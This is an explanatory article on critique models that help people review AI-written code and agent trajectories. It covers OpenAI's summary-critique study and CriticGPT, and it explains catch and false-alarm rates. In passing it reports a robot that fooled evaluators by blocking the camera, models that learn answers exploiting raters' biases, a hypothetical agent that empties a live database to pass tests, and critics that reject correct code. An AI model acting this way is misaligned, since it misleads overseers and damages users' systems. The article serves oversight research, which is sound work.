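# Critique models assisting human review of AI-written code and agent trajectories

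## What a critique is and how its help to a reviewer is measured

A critique model is an AI system that helps a person judge a piece of work, usually the work of another AI system, by writing down what is wrong with it. Someone who would miss a faulty line in a long program may still recognize the fault once a comment points to it. Researchers first tried critique models on written answers, then on computer code, and more recently on records of what AI agents did. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions, such as editing files or filling in web forms, with little human supervision.

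People review AI output partly because training depends on it. Developers fine-tune most chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind of output that earned high ratings. This rewards approval, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a flawed proxy for good behavior, since raters make mistakes and have biases. In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gave the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be holding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn more generally in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators don't check carefully, a model may learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong in ways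 that exploit the evaluators' biases.

The other reason is that somebody has to decide whether to trust AI-written code or an agent before a company runs the code or lets the agent act on its systems, and some mistakes are permanent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, mention errors ranging from deleted files to an agent erasing databases. Reviewers also have a lot to read. According to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, software developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it.

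Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that a second agent should review code and call in a person only when the agent is unsure or the stakes are high. The argument is that a human reading a list of changed lines is badly placed to find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so human approval becomes a rubber stamp. But if unaided reviewers miss subtle errors, that is also a reason to test whether help would let them catch more. Monperrus also keeps a human in charge of high-risk changes and of code for which a named person is legally accountable, where a poor judgment does the most harm.

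### Critiques, critics and teams

A critique is a text that points out specific flaws in a piece of work, usually as comments attached to quoted passages. A critic is a model trained or prompted to write critiques. Saunders and colleagues distinguish writing a critique from the simpler task of answering yes or no to whether the work contains any flaw. A reviewer who gets only a "yes" still has to search the whole work for the flaw, while a critique gives its location and a claim the reviewer can check.

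All of this assumes, as Saunders and colleagues openly state, that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Often it is. For example, a comment on a function that averages a shop's daily orders might say, "this divides by the number of orders, so it crashes on a day without any." A reviewer can check that in seconds, but might take much longer to think of it unprompted. The assumption is weaker when a comment depends on the behavior of an obscure library, or when the bug comes from the interaction of many scattered lines. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code critic, acknowledge both difficulties in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

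A human-critic team is a person who reviews work with a critic's comments at hand and may keep, edit or delete them, or add new ones. In principle, the team can outperform the critic by deleting false comments and by adding comments on flaws the critic missed. People may do neither in practice, so a good experiment compares the team with the person alone and with the critic alone.

Critics belong to a wider field called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues meant the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, and in 2022, Bowman and colleagues meant the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Researchers now also use the term for the proposed solutions,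 which are methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge reliably alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, list critics among these methods, along with debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. Another approach, described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splits a hard task into parts that people can check and builds the overall judgment from those parts.

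### Answers, artifacts and trajectories

How much a critique can help depends on what the critic and the reviewer have to read. The invented example of the shop's averaging function can illustrate all the cases.

Suppose first that a programmer asks a chatbot for the function and gets a short answer of twelve lines. To judge it, a reviewer needs the question, the answer and enough knowledge of the subject to tell right from wrong. The reviewer may need to know a lot, but all the other relevant information is in the question and answer.

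Now suppose the same lines arrive as a change to the shop's existing software. The reviewer is judging an artifact, a finished piece of work that has to fit into something larger. In software this is typically a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone reviews before the team merges it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request as a series of saved edits, the combined list of changed lines (the "diff") and information such as a title and description, all of which the reviewer reads against the earlier code. The reviewer needs more than the diff because a change that looks right there can cause errors elsewhere. For example, making the function return zero on a day without orders may look like a sensible fix but be wrong because a monthly report in another file treats the zero as a real sale. The reviewer also has to know what the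 author was trying to do and judge design choices on which, as Pereira and colleagues note, even experts disagree.

Finally, suppose an agent has to fix the crash. It reads some files, tries an edit, empties a table in the live order database to get a clean test run, and then submits a good fix. Someone who reviews only the pull request will approve it. The damage shows up only in the agent trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions, tool outputs and final result.

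To judge a trajectory, a reviewer therefore needs to know both what the agent did and what resulted. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes how well the agent worked from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent can do everything right and still fail because it hits a login wall. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that agents can also reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so they think users must review the agent's process as well as its result.

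Long trajectories make this worse. Rosset and colleagues describe tasks that run to hundreds of steps, where the decisive evidence may appear briefly in one screenshot in the middle. They also look for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, which are hard to list in advance because there are so many possibilities. Flaws are also hard to count. If an agent misreads a date at step 3 and so makes ten wrong bookings, a reviewer could count one error or eleven. Rosset and colleagues score trajectories so that one early mistake does not lower the score of every later step, but other experimenters may count differently, and their catch rates would then not be comparable.

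### What to count

The catch rate, or recall, is the share of known flaws that a reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer doesn't report. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. A reported flaw that doesn't exist is a hallucinated bug. A nitpick is a real flaw that is too trivial to matter. Nitpicks take up the reader's time, and an experimenter has to decide whether to count them as hits, as errors or separately.

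Over-rejection is the share of acceptable work that a reviewer wrongly rejects. Experiments that test only on buggy code can't measure it, because they include no acceptable work. The benchmark *Sphinx* (2026) includes bug-free changes for which the right response is "No comment." Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, pair every faulty program with a correct one written to the same requirement, so that a model can't score well just by rejecting programs. In their account, a model rejects good code because it infers a requirement that nobody stated, speculates about a crash without evidence, or treats a departure from "best practice" as a failure to do the job.

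These counts depend on the answer key. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, warns that if supposedly clean examples contain flaws, the false-alarm rate partly measures the experimenter's own mistakes. Pull requests have a related problem, because the experimenter usually knows of one bug in the change but there may be others. Pereira and colleagues therefore report how often a critic finds the known bug and, separately, what share of all its comments are useful, so that a correct comment about something else is not counted as a made-up problem.

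The result also depends on whether critiques are scored by program or by comment. If a critic flags a faulty program but gives a bogus reason, the critique counts as a catch when scored by program, but as a miss and a hallucinated bug when scored by comment.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

A critic that lists more problems is more likely both to catch a real bug and to report one that does not exist. In a hypothetical program with one serious bug, if each comment independently has a 20% chance of describing that bug and a 10% chance of describing a nonexistent one, then with *n* comments the chance of catching the bug is 1 − 0.8ⁿ and the chance of at least one hallucinated bug is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. These chances are 20% and 10% for one comment, 67% and 41% for five, and 89% and 65% for ten.

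Real comments aren't independent, and a critic that lists its strongest suspicions first will probably do worse with its tenth comment than with its first. But extra comments can still only add to the bugs caught and the false alarms raised. The same is true of running a critic several times and pooling everything it flags. Dong therefore insists that a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate that came with it. To show that one critic is better than another, an experimenter has to show that it catches more bugs at the same false-alarm rate, or raises fewer false alarms at the same catch rate. Yang and colleagues instead limit the reader's attention by counting a bug as caught only if it appears among the critic's top *k* comments, for a fixed *k*.

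### A worked example

In another example with invented numbers, 30 of 100 programs are faulty and 70 are sound, and a critic either flags each program or lets it pass.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The catch rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Over-rejection is 14 out of 70, or 20%. Precision, counted by program, is 24 out of 38, so 63% of the flags are right.

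A person who checks each flag and always judges correctly reads 38 programs instead of 100, rejecting the 24 faulty ones and clearing the 14 sound ones. That makes 94 correct decisions. Six faulty programs still get through, about 8% of the programs accepted, whereas accepting all 100 unread would have let in 30.

A reviewer who accepts every flag without reading the code makes 80 correct decisions but rejects 14 sound programs, a fifth of all the sound ones. If the model is trained on these decisions, those 14 will teach it to avoid correct code. The reviewer also accepts the six faulty programs that weren't flagged. Only someone who also reads the 62 unflagged programs can find those six, and a short list of flags makes it tempting to skip that reading.

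Giving in to that temptation is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output or comments when one's own check would have shown them to be wrong or incomplete. The opposite mistake is ignoring good flags. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as stepping in when the system errs and trusting it when it works well.

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, would judge 75 of 100 programs correctly: 65 of the 80 that the critic gets right and 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong. If they always follow the critic's flags, their score rises to 80, but they now misjudge the 10 programs that they would have judged correctly and the critic gets wrong. To reveal over-reliance, Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong.

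Precision also depends on how much of the work is faulty. If the same critic reviews 100 programs of which only 5 are faulty, it will flag 4 of those and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Its catch rate and over-rejection haven't changed, but only 17% of its flags are right. So precision measured on a test set full of bugs can greatly overstate how precise a critic will be when it reviews mostly sound code.

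### Inserted and natural bugs

To calculate a catch rate, experimenters need to know which flaws the work contains. One way is to use inserted bugs, which are flaws added on purpose. The experimenter then knows what each flaw is and where it is, and can make it as subtle or serious as the test requires. Inserted bugs also make critiques easier to grade. McAleese and colleagues point out that people may struggle to notice what a critique has left out, and a known bug gives them something definite to look for.

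The bugs that people plant differ from the mistakes that models make when writing code, so a critic could become good at spotting planted bugs and remain poor at spotting others. Researchers therefore need natural bugs, which are flaws that the author of the work, human or model, made without being asked to.

Natural bugs have their own bias, because experimenters can only use the ones that somebody has found. McAleese and colleagues note that a person had already caught each of their natural bugs once, so these bugs are likely to be easier to find. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by searching the history of software projects for both bugs that reviewers caught before a change was merged and bugs found afterwards, which they trace back to the pull request responsible. The original reviewers, at least, missed the bugs in the second group. Experimenters still can't use natural bugs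 that nobody has noticed, and inserted bugs are the nearest substitute.

Planting an error in a trajectory is complicated because an agent's later steps respond to its earlier ones. An experimenter who inserts an error at step 5 must either rewrite all the later steps or let the agent continue from there. If the agent notices the error and repairs it, the experimenter must decide whether there is still a flaw to catch.

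## Experiments on written summaries, where critiques helped people find planted flaws

Planting a flaw is easier in a short written summary than in a trajectory. A writer who knows the source text can leave out a detail or contradict a sentence in the middle, and no later steps are affected. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used such summaries to test whether a model's critiques help people find flaws. Their experiment introduced the method that McAleese and colleagues later applied to code.

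### Why checking should be easier than finding

Saunders and colleagues assume that checking a flaw is easier than finding one, and they support this with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A computer can solve problems in the class P in reasonable time. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in reasonable time, but finding one may take far longer. For example, a computer can quickly check a filled-in sudoku, but it may not be able to fill in a very large one quickly.

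In the analogy, the person is a computer with limited time and the model has unlimited computing power. People who train a model by giving it solutions to copy can only teach it what they can solve themselves, which corresponds to P. If they rate the model's own solutions instead, they only have to recognize a good one, which corresponds to NP.

Some answers are too hard even to check, and this is where a critic comes in. The next class up, written Σ₂ᴾ, contains problems of roughly this form:

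*Is there an answer such that every possible critique of it fails?*

Nobody can check every possible critique, but if a model can find the strongest one, the person only has to decide whether it is valid. They can reject the answer if it is and accept the answer otherwise. Adding a model that criticizes critiques would let the person judge problems one class higher, and so on. The idea comes from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for debates between models.

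Real critics don't have unlimited computing power, so a critic's failure to find a flaw doesn't show that there is none. The person can also misjudge the critique. And some questions lead to others that are no easier to answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

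*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critique to come with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid only if a verifier with a fixed budget upholds it, so even a true critique is excluded if it can't be confirmed within that budget.

### How the experiment worked

The task was to summarize what a passage says about one topic. In one example, the passage is an admirer's story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the topic is the setting. The model's summary describes a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, because the king is Steve from Minecraft.

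Saunders and colleagues collected over 6,000 such topics and summaries, based on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Paid contractors, called labelers, wrote summaries and critiques, and judged whether summaries had flaws and whether critiques were helpful. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate the labelers on all of these tasks. The same model therefore wrote and critiqued the summaries, so author and critic did not differ in ability.

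For the main experiment, they chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, longer than any in the training data, because they expected help to matter more there. Each passage came with three summaries: one written by the model, one written honestly by a labeler, and one written by the same labeler to mislead. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong but take a reader a long time to see through. The labeler also wrote down the intended critiques of it, usually just one.

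Other labelers then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Half of them worked alone, and the rest saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed and the ones it scored as most helpful listed first. These assisted labelers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. Six labelers worked on each question, one for each combination of summary and condition, and none had seen the passage before.

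### What labelers found with help

Labelers with help wrote about 50% more critiques. The misleading summaries allow a stricter test, because the people who wrote them could check whether other labelers had found the planted flaw and whether the rest of those labelers' critiques were valid.

| | Alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
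| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries: at least one flaw reported | 54% | 78% |
| Model-written summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The paper's introduction gives the gain on planted flaws as 50%, but a rise from 27% to 45% is a relative gain of 67%. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary for general readers, repeats the 27% and 45% and uses "50% more" only for the number of flaws found in model-written summaries. The data can't reliably distinguish a 50% gain from a 67% gain. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the gain is 18 points, with a standard error of about 7. That is good evidence that the critiques helped, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Even with critiques, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

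The share of valid critiques stayed nearly constant, whereas it would have dropped if labelers had carelessly accepted mostly bad suggestions from the model. But because the total number of critiques grew, so did the number of invalid ones. The figures in the table imply a rise from about 0.23 to 0.39 invalid critiques per summary.

The results for model-written summaries are harder to interpret because nobody knew how many of the summaries had flaws worth reporting. Labelers reported flaws in 78% of them with critiques and 54% without, but critiques that misled people into reporting flaws in good summaries would produce the same pattern. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look like a good critique of a poor one.

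They also say that some of the extra critiques were nitpicks. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though labelers found more major and critical ones too. In one randomly chosen sample from their appendix, the model had written a summary about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, and all five of its distinct critiques concerned the spelling of "principals", which should have been "principles". A labeler marked three of them as helpful. The next sample, by contrast, includes a correct critique that the article never describes a Navy ship as moving people away from coronavirus hotspots.

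Labelers on the teams relied heavily on the critic, editing only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted labelers wrote in total, and wrote about half as many of their own as unassisted labelers did. Perhaps the model had already covered what they would have written, or perhaps they looked less hard. The experiment had no condition in which the critic worked alone, so it can't show which explanation is right, or whether the teams caught more planted flaws than the model's list already contained.

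An earlier trial varied the number of model critiques shown to labelers. Labelers wrote 0.74 critiques per summary without model critiques, 1.06 when they saw four and 1.31 when they saw eight. The average time was about six minutes in all three conditions.

The team had less success with an earlier task, in which labelers chose the better of two answers and were scored against the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made individual labelers significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise, and the team dropped the task because it needed so much labeling. The model's weak result matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses such comparisons. The flaw-listing experiment shows that labelers with help list more flaws, but it does not show that they make better decisions.

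The task was also easy. OpenAI estimated that evaluating a summary takes about 10 minutes, and people understand summaries well. An easy task leaves little room for a critic to help, but critiques are also easy to check when the reader can look up the relevant sentence in the passage.

### Whether critics keep up with better answers

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability. Labelers found fewer flaws in the stronger models' summaries, but when there was a flaw to report, the stronger models more often wrote a helpful critique. Human critiques were still much more helpful than the best model's. Critiques will help less over time if models improve faster at writing convincing answers than at criticizing them. The study found the opposite trend, but the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a general law, and they hadn't tested what would happen if reinforcement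 learning trained both the answers and the critiques.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well raters can tell from a model's justification whether its answer is right. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and further training made answers much more accurate, but raters became no better at judging them, and sometimes became worse, particularly when the answer was wrong. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding outside information did. Most of the raters were language models, although a smaller study with people supported the results. This is an argument for having a separate critic, since improving a model's answers evidently doesn't make its remaining mistakes easier to see.

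### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can only help with flaws it describes. To measure how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and flawed answers (D), and critiquing answers (C).

They put all three on one scale by measuring how good an answer each ability leads to:

- **G:** The model writes one summary.
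- **D:** The model writes two summaries, and the researchers keep the one that it scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **C:** The model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary that comes off better.

Labelers can score the result by comparing the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same model. Choosing at random wins 50% of the time. Always choosing the better of two summaries wins 75%, because half the time the ordinary summary is itself the better one and the comparison is a tie.

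The differences between these scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. D minus G measures whether the model can detect its own poor answers, and C minus G measures whether its critiques help a person detect them. D minus C, the discriminator-critique gap, compares what the model can detect with what it can explain. For example, if D won 65% of the time and C won 58% (invented numbers), the model's yes-or-no judgments would pick better summaries than a person using its critiques could, so the critiques would be missing something that informs those judgments.

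On summaries, the discriminator-critique gap was positive and stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. People made better choices with eight critiques than with one, but they still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. On tasks that a program could score, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for adding six-digit numbers and for questions about a reading passage. The gap may have shrunk with model size for most of these tasks, but it grew for the reading questions.

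A negative gap is possible because someone checks the critiques but not the discriminator's answers. A model with low confidence that a particular digit of a sum is wrong can still name that digit, and the checker will confirm the guess if it is right.

A positive gap may arise because a model does not report flaws it can identify, or because it cannot put what it detects into words. OpenAI allowed for both when it wrote that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". A discriminator may pick up statistical signs of a bad answer without representing any particular flaw, much as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to say how. Saunders and colleagues suggest that on summaries it may have recognized the writing style of labelers whose work tended to attract criticism. Training is another possible cause. The model learned to critique by imitating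 people, so it was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

Whatever the cause, the gap matters for training. If a model can produce both good and bad answers but can't explain to people what is wrong with the bad ones, people will keep rewarding some of them, and training will favor the flaws that the model can't explain.

### Newer measurements

Newer work suggests that detecting and describing an error are still separate abilities, though none of the three papers below repeats the 2022 measurement.

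The closest work is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which introduces five datasets of long solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked or explained the error in most of the flawed solutions. A model must first judge whether a solution is correct and then identify any error, so it gets no credit on the second task for rejecting a flawed solution for the wrong reason.

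On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and GPT-4o were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When the researchers also gave o3 the correct solution, it named 79%. Models therefore seem to miss some errors that they could describe with more information, though the margins of error overlap slightly. On mathematics problems, the best model named 87% of the errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Another language model graded the explanations, which could favor some ways of describing an error over others.

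In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters chains of arithmetic problems in which one earlier result was wrong. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the corrupted chains. Given one corrupted and one clean chain, the probe scored the corrupted one higher more than 98% of the time. When the models stated their confidence, it was almost always extremely high or extremely low, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases. But the probe was also little better than chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. A trace of an error inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model can use or explain it.

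Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the written reasoning of models that reason before answering. On grade-school mathematics, three DeepSeek-R1 models left the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 43% of the mistakes on the same problems and 82% on a harder set.

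This silent recovery almost disappeared when the models made the mistakes themselves. On the original grade-school problems, the smallest R1 model reached a right answer from wrong reasoning in 1.9% of cases, and got both the reasoning and the answer wrong in 15.6%. The models evidently handled planted errors differently from their own, so a gap measured on planted errors may be weak evidence about natural ones.

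### Critiques of critiques

If a person can't judge whether a critique is right, a critique of that critique might help. Developers already use a version of this in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that checks mathematical proofs and reports problems. A second check, called meta-verification, examines whether those problems are real, and it greatly reduced the number of invented ones.

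Critiques can still be hard to check. One part of *FindTheFlaws* contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. For instance, an argument may correctly conclude that a program is faulty but blame the wrong lines. The best model correctly identified what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, while human experts did so only 26% of the time. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some of these cases may have no clear answer. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a stated flaw is easy to check. A reviewer who already suspects that the program is faulty has little reason to examine the argument closely.

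Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They gave 32 university graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered directly, while others read two people's answers and reasoning before choosing their own answer. Wen and colleagues call this a critique, although it is closer to a second opinion than to a list of flaws. At the next level, participants read two of these critiques as well as the original answers.

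Accuracy rose at every step. On mathematics it went from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But a critique of critiques draws on the work of five people, and five people could also just vote. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the methods at roughly equal total effort:

| Percentage correct at equal effort | Direct answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques |
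|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Most of the gain from the extra level disappears. Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points, and the extra level raises the score by more than two questions only in mathematics. Reading two answers before choosing seems to help on most of the tests, but Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because people find it easier to compare two things than to judge one alone.

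The same people also judged AI output on harder questions. Alone, participants got 44% of the mathematics questions right, while the AI model Qwen2.5-72B got 63%. Participants scored 69% after reading two of the model's answers, 70% after reading its critiques, and 66% with another level of critiques. On an English test, where the model scored 66%, participants scored 67% with the answers, 64% with critiques, and 72% with another level of critiques. So people could improve on a model that was better than they were, but adding levels of critique didn't reliably improve their judgment further.

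Models did worse than people at this kind of judging. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer only 1.1% of the time when both answers it was given were wrong, and Google's Gemma 2 9B did so 13.6% of the time. When both answers were right, Qwen kept the correct answer 98% of the time. It was mostly following the answers it read, and a critic that does this doesn't help when those answers are wrong.

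## How OpenAI trained a model to criticize code

The critic that Saunders and colleagues tested on summaries learned by imitating human-written critiques. In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that learned from people's ratings of critiques instead, so it wasn't limited to critiques people could write themselves. CriticGPT reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT and caught more inserted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

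According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming more subtle, which made them harder for the people rating its answers to spot. McAleese and colleagues started with code partly because a claimed bug is easier to verify than a complaint about an open-ended conversation, and because they expected OpenAI's future models to do research on AI alignment, much of which is programming.

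### Putting bugs into ChatGPT's code

Jan Leike, who managed the team, had described the main idea the year before in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). To measure whether AI help works, he wanted real-world tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone but have a known right answer. These requirements conflict, because if people can't judge a task, it is unclear who could supply the right answer. Leike credited William Saunders, the first author of the study on summaries, with the solution of taking a real answer and making it worse on purpose. McAleese and colleagues used altered answers for training as well as testing.

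OpenAI took questions and answers from the data used to train ChatGPT, kept the answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and extracted the largest code block from each. The programs were short, and those that contractors altered averaged about 400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 40 lines. CriticGPT could not look at other files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later code reviewer but wasn't itself suitable for deployment.

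The contractors came from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT, and their median reported experience with Python was five years. They edited each program to insert one or more subtle bugs, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. For instance, a contractor might make the shop's averaging function include canceled orders, then write, "this counts canceled orders, so the average comes out too high."

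Contractors also had to check that the bug was hard to find, by running a critic on the altered program three times and confirming that it missed the bug at least once. This test is fairly lenient and mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches 95% of the time still passes about 14% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably more subtle, both for critics and for the researchers. They replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one twice, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

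Someone at Leike's talk had raised the worry that a reviewer might learn to recognize altered answers without understanding what was wrong with them. To look for such giveaways, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, models that only classify programs as altered or unaltered. Small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did better, so the alterations evidently left no obvious trace.

In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This shows that a discriminator's score can greatly understate what a model can find, though not that critics were better overall, since these were the discriminator's worst cases. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure the gap between detecting a flaw and describing it, leaving that to future work.

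### Rating critiques when the bug is known

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it included the inserted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
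- whether it contained a made-up problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the other three

The overall rating requires some judgment. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that raises only two quibbles. The first may be more useful, even though the second contains no errors. The researchers told contractors to favor accurate, complete and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

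Contractors' ratings of critiques are less reliable when the code has no known bug. A contractor may overlook what a critique left out, be unable to check an obscure claim, or prefer the critique that reads best. Many unaltered programs also have no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them shows little about which critic is better at finding serious bugs. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can immediately see which critiques mention it.

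When two contractors rated the same critiques, they agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the program was an unaltered ChatGPT answer that had received a low rating. They agreed significantly more when the program had an inserted bug and they could read its description. These two sets of programs differ in other ways too, so the description may not explain all of the increase in agreement.

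McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any altered programs. These critics did so much worse on both inserted and natural bugs that the researchers relied on GPT-4's ratings instead of paying people to evaluate them. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model, but a shortage of data could also explain the result. They say the large majority of their training data came from altered programs, though the totals and average lengths they report imply a more even split of about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones. If nothing replaced the altered programs, the training set shrank by more than half.

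Even when contractors knew the bug, they were still biased toward their own critiques, rating them higher than independent raters did. This could teach a reward model to prefer the way contractors write. Occasionally, though, contractors rated a model's critique as more helpful or complete than their own.

### Training the critic on the ratings

OpenAI could not ask a contractor to rate every critique the model wrote during training, so it trained a reward model to predict the ratings. The reward model takes a question, a program and a critique, and returns a number. Training adjusts it until critiques that contractors ranked higher tend to get higher numbers. OpenAI trained it only on the overall rankings, so the inserted bugs influenced it only by helping contractors rank critiques well. McAleese and colleagues also trained it on as much of ChatGPT's rating data as they could.

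OpenAI then trained the critic with reinforcement learning. The critic wrote critiques of programs, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely. The algorithm changed the critic in small steps, because a large change based on a few scores could easily have made it worse. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Both models started from the same version of GPT-4, but CriticGPT received less of this training.

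A critic trained this way learns what raters reward on the programs it sees, and people had inserted most of the known bugs in CriticGPT's training. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, though it still improved on natural bugs. To separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the amount of training, they trained another model on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data for about as long as CriticGPT. On natural bugs that people had already caught, CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher catch rate than this model.

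Using a larger model also produces a better critic. McAleese and colleagues trained a series of models with different amounts of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, whether they had ChatGPT's training or CriticGPT's. The researchers extended the trend for ChatGPT and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT.

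They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the trend continues well beyond the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs, which CriticGPT had trained on and ChatGPT hadn't. The figure could be much smaller for natural bugs. The estimate also leaves out the cost of several months of contractors' work, so it doesn't mean that CriticGPT's training was 30 times cheaper.

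### Searching for a better critique

Reinforcement learning led the critic to make fewer false claims, but also to report fewer real bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic look for more problems and uses the reward model to choose among the resulting critiques. The search relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted passage of code.

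1. Start a critique with the mark that opens a quotation. This forces the critic to quote some passage and comment on it, though the critic chooses the passage. Sample four versions.
2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Reopen both by deleting the marker that ends the critique, along with any last paragraph that quotes no code, such as a closing remark that "these issues must be addressed." Then add another opening quotation mark, so that the critic has to make a further comment. Sample four continuations of each.
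4. Repeat the scoring and continuation until there have been four rounds of sampling.
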